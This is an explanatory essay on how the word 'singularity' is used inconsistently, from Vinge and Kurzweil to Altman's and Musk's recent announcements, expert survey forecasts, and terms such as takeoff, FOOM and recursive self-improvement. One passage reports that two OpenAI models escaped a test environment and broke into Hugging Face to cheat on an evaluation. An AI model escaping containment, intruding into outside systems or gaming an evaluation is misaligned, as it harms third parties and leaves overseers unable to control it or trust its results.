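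Some critics go further and treat belief in the singularity as faith. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called it fideistic, meaning based on faith rather than reason. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* pointed out that Bringsjord also set out to debunk the arguments for the singularity. People who offer arguments, even mistaken ones, are not relying on faith alone.

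On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky complained about people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and concluded that some nerds expected an unspecified huge event. He called this "Apocalyptism" and found it even more annoying than mixing up the serious meanings.

Mixing the meanings can lead people to dismiss ideas they already accept. A commenter under *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* first read about the singularity in something like Wikipedia's list of pseudosciences. The article was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, so the commenter dismissed the whole set of ideas. Yet the commenter still believed that AI was achievable and would profoundly affect the world, which is a belief in the singularity in one common sense of the word.

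### Announcements that it has begun

In June 2025 the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He used several meanings of the word in one blog post:

- An event horizon suggests a limit to prediction. Yet Altman predicts a good deal, including robots that may do real-world tasks in 2027 and people who still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.
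- He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which points towards an intelligence explosion.
- He expects the cost of intelligence to fall almost to the cost of electricity, which would be cheap AI. An average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 20,000 queries.
- He writes that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will choose to "plug in", which would be posthuman modification.
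- He describes all this as one smooth exponential curve, which is accelerating change.

Altman's best evidence is that some scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive. If they are right, research is speeding up, but this doesn't make brain implants more likely to work. He also remarks that an exponential curve always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. Kelly makes the same point, which undermines Altman's announcement, because on such a curve June 2025 was no more past a horizon than any other month.

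Altman's claim in the post that enormous changes can feel ordinary to the people living through them is coherent, and quite plausible for cheap AI. But it is hard to reconcile with a prediction horizon, and readers had to choose a meaning for themselves. In *Past the event horizon?*, published in *Fortune*, Kahn (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, though Altman had not defined it that way.

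Sam Altman seems to enjoy the ambiguity. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* quotes his six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". He said it was about either the simulation hypothesis or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens, and that he liked how it worked in many other ways.

In July 2026 Sam Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, presented the two events together and asked Brian Jackson, a research director at a consulting firm, for his opinion. Jackson said that a singularity would involve losing control of an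 AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and that this had not happened. He was right about the incident, but none of the five meanings requires an AI to choose its own goals, and Quiroz-Gutierrez does not quote Altman as basing his claim on the break-in.

Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, judged Altman's claim by a different definition. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, they write that the term "has a precise meaning", which they credit to Vinge's 1993 essay. By their definition, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. But Vinge's essay uses the word in several senses, and two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve improving humans.

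Riemer and Peter's main objection is that a language model can't change while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards, and making a better one takes another training run, which people have to start. This is correct, and it rules out a model that rewrites itself as it works. But Good's machine only has to design its successor, much as human engineers can improve a computer without improving their own brains. Riemer and Peter also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake us. If so, superintelligence is harder to define. But an employer could still compare prices for each task, so this objection hardly applies to cheap AI.

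Musk has been even less consistent. In January 2026, according to LaPresse (2026), he said that we had entered the singularity and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". An event horizon is a point of no return, but an irreversible change can still be entirely predictable. Later that month he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest. The Star reported this forecast under the headline *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026).

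At the end of January, Elon Musk called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "just the very early stages of the singularity", and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). The fraction is about one part in twenty trillion. If the measure is how little of the Sun's energy a society uses, earlier societies such as Rome were also in the very early stages of the singularity.

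The forecast from Davos is the most useful of these statements because it can turn out to be false. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, a record anyone can check. An announcement that the singularity has begun can't be checked until Musk says which singularity he means.

Reporters add to the confusion when they explain the word. Ma wrote in *Fortune* that Kurzweil's singularity is the merging of human and artificial intelligence. Six months later in the same magazine, Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. But Kurzweil puts the merger on a smooth curve and has published dated predictions for decades.

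### Every task and every occupation

Even experts given careful definitions can answer similar questions very differently. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the median years for a 50 percent chance, with those from a similar survey a year earlier.

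| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the researchers asked about occupations were probably not more sceptical to begin with. Perhaps the word "occupation" made them think of more than the work of a surgeon or teacher, such as the trust that people place in them, although the question was only about what machines could do. This group also answered questions about particular occupations first, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

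Both questions describe something close to cheap general AI, and neither contains the word "singularity". A journalist could have reported from the same survey that experts expected the singularity in 2047 or in 2116. These forecasts are now outdated, since AI has solved a major mathematical problem decades before researchers in a later survey expected.

### Where a loose word does little harm

Vinge and Kurzweil combined the meanings on purpose, because they thought one development would lead to the next. One name can reasonably cover a chain of causes. Historians use "Industrial Revolution" for steam engines, factories and the growth of cities, and can argue about how each led to the next without giving up the name.

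The futurist David Wood builds such a combination into his definition. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he complains that people use the word in at least four ways. For the company Singularity University, for example, it means little more than the disruption of an industry, as when digital cameras replaced film. He considers all four parts of his own definition important. The singularity must be an unprecedented break in human history, be triggered by AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans, take at most about a decade, and have an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee.

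This is clear, but it makes the singularity less likely than any of its parts. If superintelligent AI transformed the world over fifteen years, Wood would have to say that no singularity had occurred. He does deal well with the worry that we can't plan for an unforeseeable outcome. If a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, we can predict that the result will be terrible without knowing when the bomb will explode.

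In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposed a useful test, which is to bar both sides from using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Allen and Kurzweil would still have disagreed about whether people would build human-level AI by 2045, and the word "singularity" did harm mainly by drawing the replies away from that question. Kokotajlo and Erdil barely need the test, because they put probabilities on a clearly described event.

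Altman's dispute with Riemer and Peter is much smaller once the test is applied. Altman thinks AI is speeding up research. Riemer and Peter accept that models help to improve parts of the systems they run in, and that AI is changing how people work. Altman admits that this "isn't the same thing" as an AI updating its own code without people. They still disagree about whether superintelligence is close, or even a meaningful goal, but most of Riemer and Peter's article about frozen networks isn't relevant to that question.

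### Dropping the word

Sandberg mentions critics who would prefer to give up the word altogether, and cites the writer Tim Tyler. Anissimov came close to this view in 2009, when the founding of Singularity University brought the word back into the news. According to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, he argued that competing interpretations had left the word without any useful meaning. He cared about the creation of superintelligence, which he thought would have a huge impact whether the rest of technology was speeding up, slowing down or standing still. "The rest is just decoration," he wrote. He later proposed keeping the word for something close to the creation of superintelligence.

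AISafety.info, an educational site, describes the term "singularity" as inconsistent and no longer much used among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its replacements include "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" for the transition to superintelligence, and "FOOM" for a very sudden takeoff.

These terms are narrower, but several have changed in meaning. People who predict a "slow takeoff" may still expect extremely fast change. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined it in 2018 as a takeoff in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, so readers who assume that "slow" rules one out will misunderstand him. "FOOM" often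 suggests an AI that improves itself, but Yudkowsky, who popularized the term, now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce a big enough leap first.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has perhaps drifted furthest. The programmer Willison (2026) defines it on his blog as AI systems helping to train their successors, which is much weaker than older definitions. In September 2026 he joked that the term was OpenAI's "new AGI", after the company published two pieces about it on one day. OpenAI's evidence included a chart showing that its median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August.

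| What "recursive self-improvement" might mean | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI helps people train its successors | Yes |
| AI designs and trains its successors without people | No |
| A model rewrites its own network as it works | Not in the language models people use |
| Each gain makes the next one come faster, again and again | Not shown; METR found one speed-up |

The differences matter when a company makes a promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement*, readers argued over a passage in a book by Nate Silver in which Altman apparently said OpenAI did not plan to do this. One commenter thought people use the term for two separate things. The difference may be whether a human has to step in at every round, a safeguard Altman had proposed in 2015. If so, OpenAI could keep such a promise in the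 strict sense while all its researchers used AI to build the next model. A law against recursive self-improvement would have the same loophole unless it specified what people must still do themselves.
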